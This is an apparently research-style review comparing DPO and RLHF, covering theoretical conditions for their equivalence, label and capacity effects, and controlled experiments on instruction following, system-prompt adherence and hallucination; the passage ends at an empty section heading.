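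The counterexample depends heavily on the reference model giving $y_3$ zero probability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a million. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) then has a finite implicit reward for $y_3$, and a reward model could assign $y_3$ the same reward without fitting the data any worse, since $y_3$ appears in no pair. With a beta of 0.1, rating $y_3$ about 1.5 above $y_1$ is enough to make (0.1, 0, 0.9) the RLHF optimum too. So when the reference model covers every answer and the reward model is unrestricted, the two methods have the same set of optima, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues' result.

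In practice, RLHF and DPO still differ in what keeps the probability of $y_3$ low. In RLHF, the policy moves towards $y_3$ only if the reward model overrates it. If the reward model rates $y_3$ level with $y_1$, the KL penalty keeps the probability of $y_3$ at about two in a million. The DPO loss does nothing to keep $y_3$ improbable, but it doesn't push the policy towards $y_3$ either. If the policy were a table with one adjustable score per answer, gradient descent from the reference model would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, so the probabilities would end near (1, 0, 0). The counterexample shows that the DPO loss permits policies that training will usually not find. In a neural network, though, the answers share parameters, and Razin and colleagues did see probability move to answers outside the pair.

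Xu and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with reference probabilities well above zero, training small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each and leaving many of the answers out of the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of some of these omitted answers, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, which is a much smaller increase than a jump from 0 to 0.9. The reward model also overrated some of them, but PPO kept their probability low because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates.

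### When the policy can't express the optimum

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so it can't set each answer's probability independently, although the original derivation of DPO assumes it can. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when this assumption fails. Among the reward functions that the policy can express, DPO picks the one whose predicted preferences come closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. The weights make no difference if the true reward is in that set, but if it isn't (the "misspecified" case), the result depends on which answers people compared.

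Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can favour the first answer only at the expense of the second. The reference model has $\theta = 0$. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO correctly learns that the first is better than the third and raises $\theta$ to match, which takes probability away from the best answer. Gopalan and colleagues prove this for large values of beta. Working the same example through with a beta of 1 gives these policies:

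| Policy | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons first against third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons first against second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO can thus leave the model worse than it started, even with unlimited clean labels and a perfect optimiser. The reference model gives every answer a probability of one third, so poor coverage isn't the cause. The RLHF row, however, assumes that the reward model has learned the true rewards. In a real dataset this lopsided, few comparisons would involve the second answer, so the reward model might estimate its reward poorly.

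Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable term to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's larger gain fits their explanation, but the extra terms might also help for other reasons.

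Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, separate two sources of difference between DPO and RLHF. One would remain even with unlimited data and exact optimisation, and comes from what the networks can represent. The other comes from having a limited number of labels. They measure performance by the RLHF objective itself, using the true reward. With unlimited data, they find the following:

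| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal, and both optimal | DPO optimal, RLHF equal or worse |
| Policy can't | RLHF the best this policy network allows, DPO equal or worse | Either can win |

A reward model much smaller than the policy is a plausible instance of the top-right cell. InstructGPT, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. The bottom-left cell may be just as common, because a policy has more to learn than a reward model does. Take an answer of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. A reward model scores the finished answer. A policy has to choose $a$ first, so the right probability for $a$ depends on how well the answer is likely to continue. In the optimal policy, the value of choosing $a$ is

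$$q^*(a) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, a)}\left[e^{r^*(x, ab)/\beta}\right].$$

The optimal policy combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities, and in longer answers it does so at every token. A simple reward can therefore correspond to a complicated policy.

In the bottom-right cell, where no available reward function is correct, DPO and RLHF do equally well if the policy and the reward model can express the same reward functions. Any fitted reward function will be wrong somewhere, but where the errors fall depends on the training pairs. Offline DPO and the RLHF reward model both use pairs drawn from the reference model, so they are most accurate on the kind of answers the reference model gives. Online DPO uses pairs drawn from the current policy, so its errors end up on answers that the policy no longer gives. Shi and colleagues prove that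 this can make its final policy strictly better than those from offline DPO and RLHF.

The comparison is a little unfair to RLHF because its version of online DPO receives true preference labels for the new pairs. An RLHF pipeline would have the same advantage if it collected new labels and refitted its reward model. Iterative DPO with labels from a fixed reward model gets no new information about what people prefer. When the policy is too weak but the reward model is not, online DPO can still fall short of RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it converge faster.

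Shi and colleagues checked the table on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using safety preferences. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF outperformed online DPO. When they left the policy unrestricted and trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO outperformed RLHF. The model is old and small by today's standards, and they set up each condition deliberately, so the test supports the direction of the effects but can't show which condition a large model is in.

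### Limited labels and sparse rewards

The second gap appears even when both networks could represent the correct solution. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which each token is described by $d$ features, but the reward for the first token is sparse, meaning it depends on only $k$ of them. Reward-model training can exploit this sparsity by searching for a solution that uses few features. DPO can't, because its policy has to learn $q^*$ for the first token, which averages over continuations and so depends on all $d$ features.

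Error here means the average squared error in predicted reward differences. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error is at most of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. If $k$ is small, RLHF needs far fewer pairs for the same accuracy.

The practical saving is less clear. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, a typical number for a 7-billion-parameter model, $k \log d$ is then between 0.35 and 0.62 times $d$, a saving of 1.6 to 2.9 times if we ignore the unknown constants in both bounds. The favourable rate also applies to an estimator restricted to $k$ features, which is hard to compute. For an estimator that is easier to compute, the bound is $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is no longer better than $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough for the lower bound on DPO to apply, roughly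 $d^2$. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. In Shi and colleagues' GPT-2 test, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, separate reward models did beat DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier compared the two methods in a setting where rewards are linear in their features and policies are log-linear. Apart from a term that both methods share, the shortfall in true reward is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $d_P/(\beta n)$ for DPO, where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of reward and policy parameters and $n$ is the number of preference pairs. Setting $\beta$ to about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ makes the DPO term $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the policy has ten times as many parameters as the reward model, DPO would then need ten times as many pairs as RLHF for the same guarantee.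 Shi and colleagues' result goes further, since in their task the gap exists even when the two parameter counts are equal.

Nika and colleagues also find that when rewards aren't linear, RLHF has an error that more data can't remove. DPO's error also has an extra term, equal to beta times the divergence between the best log-linear policy and the true optimum. They conclude that lowering beta as data grows makes this term vanish, but this works only if the divergence doesn't grow as fast as beta falls.

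### Must the optimal policy prefer the chosen answer?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose one more condition. "Conditional" in their title describes the equivalence and has nothing to do with conditional helpfulness. They claim that the two methods optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the chosen answer in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for the optimal policy, this requires

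$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x, y_w) - r^*(x, y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the KL penalty outweighs the reward and the optimal policy goes on favouring it.

In the worked pair from the previous section, the reference model favoured the rejected answer by 5 units of log-probability, and beta was 0.1. The condition therefore holds only if the reward lead is above 0.5, which means that at least 62% of people prefer the chosen answer. If only 57% do, the reward lead is 0.3. The RLHF optimum then narrows the log-probability gap from 5 to 2, so it still favours the rejected answer and the condition fails. But DPO has the same optimum. When 57% of the labels favour the chosen answer, its loss is lowest at an implicit reward margin of 0.3, which also leaves a gap of 2.

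Yang and colleagues' proof reaches a different result because every label in it favours the chosen answer, so DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the margin. With such labels, the best margin is infinite whether or not the condition holds, and so is the best gap between the chosen and rejected answers' rewards in an RLHF reward model. In an appendix, they accept that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever answer the optimal policy prefers, and one of their later formulas gives DPO the same optimum as RLHF. The condition therefore marks where the objective shared by both methods stops ranking the chosen answer first, rather than where the methods diverge. This matters to anyone who expected either method to guarantee that ranking.

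They report that 45.5% of pairs break the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct with a beta of 0.1. A split close to half is not surprising, because a longer answer tends to have a lower log-probability whatever its quality. Their average reward lead also works out at only 0.02, for which the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50.5% preference. The rewards were probably on some other scale, and larger rewards would reduce the number of pairs that break the condition.

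Their experiments are more informative about the reference model. They deliberately weakened it by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% of the data, then trained on the rest. DPO scored 17.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, scored 27.6. DPO evidently works badly with a poor reference model. They didn't run RLHF from the same starting point, so RLHF might have done just as badly.

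### Predictions for experiments

Swamy and colleagues tried to meet the conditions of their theorem in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, starting the policy and the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint, giving both the same preference data, and using DPO for both offline and online training. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they reduced the data. The theorem predicts no such advantage, because a reward model fitted to the same pairs adds no information about what people want.

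The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Training then finds a simple reward model first, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. If the explanation is right, the online version's advantage should also vanish when judging is no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the online version gained about one point at most. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge can't assess without in effect knowing that summary. These two tests changed the source of the labels as well as the difficulty of the task, so their results are suggestive but not decisive.

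These results suggest that RLHF should do better on long answers that are easy to judge, especially with an accurate reward model, and that DPO should match or outperform it when the reward model is weak. DPO's results should also depend on the mix of pairs in the data. Shi and colleagues expect the gap between the methods to widen as labels become scarce, but Swamy and colleagues saw little change. None of the theorems gives the size of the gap for a particular language model, and most assume exact optimisation, whereas actual DPO runs stop after a few passes through the data.

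The theorems are least helpful for judging whether either method teaches a model to follow the current instruction. In the original derivation, the vaccine question under a one-sentence system prompt and the same question under a full-explanation prompt are two unrelated values of the prompt $x$, so preference pairs for one don't constrain the other. A trained model's behaviour under an instruction that wasn't in its data comes from how the network generalises, which the equivalence between DPO and RLHF doesn't cover.

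## Controlled experiments: does DPO improve instruction following over SFT alone?

Experimenters can measure what DPO adds by training a copy of an SFT model with DPO and giving both models the same tests. Instruction following improves in most such experiments, but the gain depends heavily on the preference pairs and tends to be larger when a model judges the answers than when a program checks them.

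### Fourteen sets of preference pairs

Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest experiment of this kind. They trained the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B with DPO separately on each of 14 preference datasets, then tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. Their instruction-following score is the average of the scores on IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 and AlpacaEval 1, which is older than AlpacaEval 2 and uses a weaker baseline.

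| Preference pairs | Number of pairs | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 44.2 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged scores | 60,908 | 52.8 | 69.3 | 91.9 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 51.1 | 67.6 | 92.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 50.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 47.8 | 68.2 | 93.1 |
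| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 93.1 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 44.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 |
| PRM800K | 6,949 | 43.4 | 54.7 | 91.9 |

GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, which come from 17 models, and also produced the rankings in Nectar. The Chatbot Arena labels are votes by members of the public, the StackExchange labels are upvotes on posted answers, and PRM800K pairs right and wrong solutions to maths problems.

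DPO on the best of the 14 datasets raised instruction following by 8.6 points. Eight others raised it by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and PRM800K lowered it slightly. Some of these models still changed considerably in other ways. Training on the StackExchange pairs, for example, raised truthfulness by almost 11 points but instruction following by only 0.4.

Training on the Chatbot Arena pairs greatly improved instruction following but reduced safety by much more. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. One of the two safety benchmarks also tests whether a model refuses unsafe requests, so a model that had become more willing to comply with any request would lose points there too.

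The gain from UltraFeedback also appeared when Ivison and colleagues repeated the recipe with a second base model, Llama 3 8B. DPO raised the instruction-following score from 42.6 to 50.4, while the reasoning score fell from 58.6 to 56.2.

### What the instruction-following average hides

IFEval is the only one of the three averaged benchmarks that doesn't use GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 also produced UltraFeedback's labels, so DPO on these pairs moves the model towards the kind of answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

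Ivison and colleagues report only the average over three benchmarks for their DPO models. That average rose by 8.6 points, a total of 25.8, and the two AlpacaEval scores started low enough that they could account for the whole gain.

Another of their experiments gives some idea of the likely split. They had the SFT model write 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs picked the best one. This raises the scores without any further training of the policy:

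| | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 78.9 | 5.0 | 43.4 |
| Best of 16, 13B reward model | 91.6 | 20.5 | 47.1 |
| Best of 16, 70B reward model | 92.6 | 22.4 | 51.0 |

IFEval contributed about 12% of the total gain with the smaller reward model and about 20% with the larger one. If DPO's 25.8 points divided in the same way, IFEval rose by roughly 3 to 5 points. This estimate is rough, because picking among answers differs from training and the two sets of measurements are not exactly comparable (the three SFT scores average 42.4 here instead of 44.2). Still, it suggests that UltraFeedback's labels favour answers that obey constraints, but much less strongly than they favour answers a judge likes.

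The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. Ivison and colleagues trained one model with PPO for three passes through the UltraFeedback prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout, but its IFEval score peaked halfway through the first pass and then fell. A rising average can therefore hide a decline in how well a model follows constraints, though this run doesn't show when that decline would begin under DPO.

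### Pairs built around the system prompt

General preference data contain few explicit constraints, so a fairer test of DPO might use pairs labelled by how well each answer meets such constraints. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built pairs of this kind in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*. GPT-4o mini expanded descriptions of chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store into system prompts, each with several constraints, such as a word limit or a topic to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote five answers at each turn of a conversation, and GPT-4o mini checked every answer against every constraint. In the ordinary DPO condition, the chosen answer was the one that met more constraints.

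The experiments used two benchmarks. SysBench has 500 conversations of five turns each, and a model judges whether the answers obey the system prompt. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns, and a program checks the answers. The SysBench columns below give the share of answers that met every constraint, and the Multi-IF columns give average accuracy.

| Model | SysBench: start | SFT | DPO | Multi-IF: start | SFT | DPO |
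|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.9 | 60.8 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 68.1 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 56.6 | 54.7 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 60.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 70.2 | 74.2 | 79.2 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 76.1 |

DPO beat SFT on both benchmarks for all four models. The SFT and DPO columns report separate branches trained from the same starting model, so they don't show the effect of applying DPO after this round of SFT. Comparing "start" with "DPO" comes closer to that, because the developers had already instruction-tuned the starting models. The two branches also used different training data, since GPT-4o mini wrote the SFT answers.

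Compared with the starting models, DPO raised scores by 6 to 11 points on SysBench but by less than one point on Multi-IF, where Qwen 2.5 7B lost 0.1 points. DPO therefore leads SFT on Multi-IF mostly because SFT lowered the scores. SysBench resembles the training data, with constraints in a system prompt over several turns, and Multi-IF doesn't. The models seem to have learned to follow system prompts like those they trained on, without becoming much better at following constraints in general.

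The models' better adherence to system prompts on SysBench is unlikely to be just the result of a more pleasing style, which would be expected to raise scores for ordinary answers too. Those scores fell slightly after DPO. On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark in which a judge rates general answer quality, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 5.34 to 5.18 and the 70B model from 6.15 to 5.92.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, also used system prompts written for real applications, taken from the GPT Store and HuggingChat, a similar service. They found that fine-tuning on realistic data considerably improved adherence to system prompts. So did classifier-free guidance, which requires no training and amplifies the system prompt's effect on each token as the model writes. They still judged that no current technique ensures that a model follows its system prompt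 when a user's message conflicts with it.

### How a label can teach a model to break an instruction

Huang and colleagues think that ordinary DPO gained less than it could have because of a flaw in the labels. Suppose a system prompt asks for an answer that is under 200 words, avoids jargon and ends with a question. One answer is short and plain but doesn't end with a question. Another ends with a question but is long and full of jargon. The short answer is labelled as chosen because it meets two constraints rather than one, even though it lacks the closing question.

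The DPO loss does not represent why the short answer was preferred. A training step makes the entire short answer more likely and the entire long answer less likely, including the long answer's closing question, which the system prompt asked for. To that extent, the pair teaches the model to leave the question out.

This problem disappears if the chosen answer does at least as well as the rejected one on every constraint. When Huang and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, they could build such a pair for only 63% of the prompts. At least one answer met every constraint for 59% of prompts with fewer than five constraints, and for 23% of prompts with five or more. Longer and more detailed system prompts therefore produce worse labels.

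Their remedy, reverse preference optimisation (RPO), changes the prompt instead of the answers. In the example, it rewrites the third constraint so that the answer must not end with a question. The short answer now meets all three constraints and beats the long one on each. RPO then makes a second pair from the same two answers, with a system prompt that asks for more than 200 words, technical language and a closing question. In this pair, the long answer is chosen.

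The two pairs rank the same answers in opposite orders, like the word-limit pairs in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*. RPO extends that idea to any constraint with a clear opposite. Some constraints have none, such as a target audience of high-school girls. Annotators checked 500 reversals and found 89% acceptable. The faulty reversals were typically too narrow, such as turning "must end with an exclamation mark" into "must end with a period".

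RPO scored 1.8 to 6.6 points above ordinary DPO on SysBench and 2.2 to 3.2 points above it on Multi-IF. The Multi-IF result matters more because ordinary DPO had barely changed that score and the benchmark is unlike the training data.

RPO differs from DPO in two other ways, but neither explains most of the gain. Its loss includes a margin that grows with the number of constraints on which the two answers differ. Without this margin, RPO still scored 69.8 on SysBench with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 66.7 for DPO and 71.3 for full RPO. RPO also gets more pairs from the same answers. When Huang and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 pairs, RPO scored 70.9. DPO scored only 66.8 even with 20,000 pairs. They used a single beta of 0.1 throughout, so a better-tuned DPO baseline might have narrowed the gap.

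### When DPO did worse than SFT

Instruction-following scores can also overstate how reliably a model follows instructions, because benchmarks usually test each request in only one wording. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, wrote nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three rephrase the request, three add a harmless extra formatting constraint, and three change the details, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes the original and all nine variants.

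Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct passed 73.0% of the original prompts but only 34.8% of the sets of ten. When it answered each original prompt ten times, it passed every time on 53.0% of them, so random variation explains only part of the drop.

To improve this score, Dong and colleagues made about 6,600 more variants of the IFEval prompts for training. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answered each one 16 times, and a program identified the answers that passed. SFT on the passing answers raised Qwen's score above 45%, while SFT on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, lowered it slightly. DPO on the IFEval variants did worse than SFT on them.

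Their explanation resembles Huang and colleagues' diagnosis. An answer that fails a prompt may still meet some of the prompt's constraints, so lowering the answer's probability can also lower the probability of the parts that were right. They call the experiment exploratory and draw no conclusions from it about which method to use.

The way they chose rejected answers may have done more harm. If none of the 16 answers to a prompt failed, they used the longest one as the rejected answer. This was probably common, because Llama 3.3 70B passed 85.6% of the original IFEval prompts in all ten attempts. Both answers in these pairs obeyed the instruction, so the pairs only trained the model to prefer shorter answers. That preference is irrelevant to most of IFEval's constraints and makes minimum word counts harder to meet.

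The comparison also favoured SFT because all the answers came from a model ten times the size of Qwen. SFT trains directly on the larger model's successful answers, whereas DPO learns from the difference between two of its answers. As in Huang and colleagues' table, DPO and SFT were alternatives, not successive stages. The result is therefore good evidence that DPO with badly constructed pairs can do worse than imitating a strong model, but weak evidence about what DPO adds to a model that has already had the same SFT.

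SFT's own gain should be discounted somewhat because the training and test prompts are variants of the same 541 originals, although Dong and colleagues removed exact matches from the training set.

### Whether SFT has to come first

In theory, DPO needs a reference model that already gives good answers reasonable probability. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) includes results for DPO without such a model. The study applied SFT and DPO separately to two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA 1 and Mistral 7B, and to an instruction-tuned version of each. Training used LoRA and QLoRA, which add a small number of new weights and leave the original ones unchanged. Every result comes from five runs.

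SFT generally did better than DPO on the pretrained models, by a wide margin on instruction-following tasks, but DPO did better on the instruction-tuned models. The instruction-following results come from AlpacaEval, so they depend on a GPT-4 judge.

The clearest figures come from a toxicity test. The models continued 1,000 prompts likely to draw toxic text, and a separate model scored the results, with higher scores being better. The training data was BeaverTails, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

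| Starting model | Before | SFT, helpful | DPO, helpful | SFT, harmless | DPO, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (pretrained) | 1.26 | 1.57 | -9.38 | 1.86 | -3.70 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.27 | 1.15 | 2.17 | 1.98 | 3.52 |

DPO made the pretrained model far worse, even when the pairs rewarded harmless answers. The same training gave the instruction-tuned model its best score. The pretrained model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed at 59% after DPO, so it had evidently kept its knowledge but lost the ability to write acceptable text. The paper suggests that a pretrained model can't represent the reward well enough for DPO to work. It recommends instruction tuning with SFT before DPO when the aim is an explicit preference such as harmlessness.

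An instruction-tuned model may not need another round of SFT before DPO. Huang and colleagues applied their preference training both directly to the Instruct models and after their own SFT stage, and found no significant difference. In several cases, that SFT stage had made the model worse.

### Which pairs help most

More preference pairs of the same kind seem to add little. Ivison and colleagues cut three of their large datasets to 60,908 pairs each, and the instruction-following score rose slightly every time. With StackExchange, the score rose from 44.6 to 46.7, although the full set had more than eight times as many pairs. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs worked about as well as training on HH-RLHF's 158,530. Huang and colleagues saw no consistent improvement when they increased DPO's data from 5,000 pairs to 20,000.

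Better labels helped more. In UltraFeedback, each answer has an overall score and separate scores for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. When Ivison and colleagues chose the pairs by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score, instruction following rose from 51.1 to 52.8. The 1.7-point difference could be partly noise, but the prompts and the pool of answers were the same in both cases.

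Studies disagree somewhat about how the quality of the answers in preference pairs affects DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones has a fairly limited effect. Ivison and colleagues tested a similar claim by building three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs from strong, middling and weak models. The strong group included GPT-4, and the weak group included Alpaca 7B and Pythia 12B.

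| Source of both answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.2 |
| Strong models | 47.6 |
| Middling models | 48.2 |
| Weak models | 46.2 |

Answers from strong models gave no advantage over those from middling ones. Even weak models' answers produced a 2-point gain, so DPO can learn from comparisons between answers too poor to use as demonstrations. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the preference judgements matter more than the quality of the answers.

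Both answers in each pair came from the same group, so this doesn't quite refute the claim about chosen answers. Two answers from strong models are likely to be close in quality, which gives DPO less to learn from. Huang and colleagues measured this effect with RPO, using 5,000 pairs in each condition. Training on pairs that differed on one constraint gave a SysBench score of 67.7, compared with 70.3 for two constraints and 69.9 for three or more. They attribute the lower score to errors by the model that checks the constraints, since one mistake can reverse the label on a pair with only one difference.

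Ivison and colleagues also conclude that the choice of prompts matters more than the strength of the models that answered them. Their figures for instruction following give this little support. UltraFeedback draws its prompts from several older collections, and the scores for single collections ranged from 45.4 to 50.3, but the lowest came from a collection of only 811 prompts. The two with about 10,000 prompts scored 48.7 and 48.1, and the two with about 20,000 scored 48.9 and 50.3. Among collections of similar size, the prompts made no more difference than the models did.

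Mixing preference pairs with different aims can cancel DPO's benefit. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, DPO improved Mistral 7B Instruct's toxicity score from 1.27 to 3.52 when trained on harmless pairs and to 2.17 when trained on helpful pairs, but training on both together lowered it to -0.03. The paper attributes this to similar prompts having conflicting preferences. RPO's pairs conflict even more sharply, because the same two answers swap between preferred and rejected, but the system prompt specifies which preference applies.

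## Tests that remove or change the prompt: does DPO learn to use the instruction?

Most of the controlled experiments don't show how much of DPO's gain depends on the instruction. Removing or changing the instruction, during or after training, tests this more directly. The available tests mostly concern images, word limits and safety rules.

### When ignoring the instruction pays

Take the vaccine question with one short and one long answer. The long answer wins when the system prompt says "explain in detail", and the short one wins when it says "one sentence". Suppose training produces a policy that favours the long answer under both prompts, with an implicit reward margin of 1. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(1) \approx 0.313$ on pairs where the long answer won and $-\log \sigma(-1) \approx 1.313$ on pairs where the short one won. The average depends on how often each prompt appears in the data:

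| Policy | Half of each prompt | Nine "in detail" to one "one sentence" |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Favours long answers everywhere, margin 1 | 0.813 | 0.413 |
| Best policy that ignores the instruction | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Follows the instruction, margin 1 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

Always favouring long answers gives a higher loss than no training on the even mix, but it removes a large part of the loss on the nine-to-one mix. On the nine-to-one mix, the best policy that ignores the instruction does almost as well as one that follows it with a margin of 1. A developer who sees the loss fall from 0.693 to 0.325 therefore can't tell from the loss whether the model uses the system prompt.

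This can also happen with less lopsided data. With a margin of 1, always favouring the longer answer gives a lower DPO loss than the untrained policy if the longer answer wins more than 62% of the pairs. The longer answer won about 64% of the OpenAssistant pairs described earlier.

DPO gives misranked pairs more weight than correctly ranked ones, 0.73 against 0.27 at a margin of 1. But the nine-to-one mix has so many more correctly ranked pairs that their total weight is still more than three times as large. The two totals become equal at a margin of about 2.2, and from there the policy can lower the loss only by treating the two system prompts differently. The data therefore give the policy an incentive to learn the instruction, but it comes from a tenth of the pairs, and a short training run may end before it has much effect.

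### Removing images and captions

The plainest removal test used a model that answers questions about images. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs that each included an image, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a benchmark for invented details in which GPT-4 scores answers from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. Bunny could therefore learn what DPO taught it from the questions and answers alone.

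Ordinary DPO raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, though, so there was little improvement for the images to explain. It's also unclear how far the result applies to text instructions. Bunny combines an image encoder with an existing language model, and it learned to connect the two from a comparatively small set of images. The language model has processed text from the start of its training, so it may be less likely to overlook a written instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest that DPO may also lead models to neglect other parts of an input, but their experiment covers only images.

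Their remedy, mDPO, adds comparisons that keep the question and chosen answer the same and change only the image. The model learns to give the answer a higher implicit reward with the original image than with a random crop covering less than 20% of it. Because the two inputs differ, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels as it does in DPO. A further loss term keeps the implicit reward of the chosen answer positive, to prevent likelihood displacement.

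With mDPO, Bunny's score rose to 2.96, and 42% of its answers contained invented details, compared with 56% under ordinary DPO. LLaVA 1.5 7B, a larger model, started at 2.19 and scored 2.14 with ordinary DPO and 2.39 with mDPO. Some of the gain may come from mDPO's extra term rather than its image comparisons. Part of the improvement may also come from describing less, since Bunny mentioned 67% of the objects present in a second set of images, compared with 74% under DPO.

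Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, ran a different test, in which they removed part of the input after training. Their pairs contained an image, a question and an accurate caption, with one answer that described the image correctly and one that mentioned something absent from it. They trained Qwen2-VL 2B on these pairs and then measured its implicit reward margin with the full input $x$ and with the caption removed, $x'$. The difference is the contextual preference gain:

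$$\text{CPG} = \big[\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)\big] - \big[\hat{r}_\theta(x', y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x', y_l)\big].$$

Over 2,000 training examples, the gain from the caption clustered near zero for DPO and two of its variants. Ko and colleagues call this context blindness, but the result can be read more narrowly because the image stayed in the input, where the model could find the same information. The implicit reward also measures change from the reference model, so a gain of zero means that the caption helps the trained policy tell the answers apart only as much as it helped the reference model. The model may have used the caption before DPO and may still use it.

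Captions also affected what the model learned during training, even though removing them later barely changed its margins. On Object HalBench, another test for invented objects, the hallucination rate was 6.0% after DPO without captions and 2.5% after DPO with them.

The general worry remains because the DPO loss can fall to zero without the context contributing to the preference, as described in an appendix to the paper. The proposed remedy adds one loss term that increases the contextual gain and another that applies DPO to the input without the caption. Adding both terms cut the hallucination rate from 2.5% to 1.6%, but adding either one alone raised it.

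The paper includes one trial on text, with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, in which the remedy compares the margin given the user's prompt with the margin given no prompt. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 24.1 to 25.9. The trial is weak evidence that text models trained with DPO have the same problem, because the gain is small, the benchmark never varies the instruction for a given request, and Ko and colleagues did not measure the contextual gain for text.

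### Length, with and without a word limit

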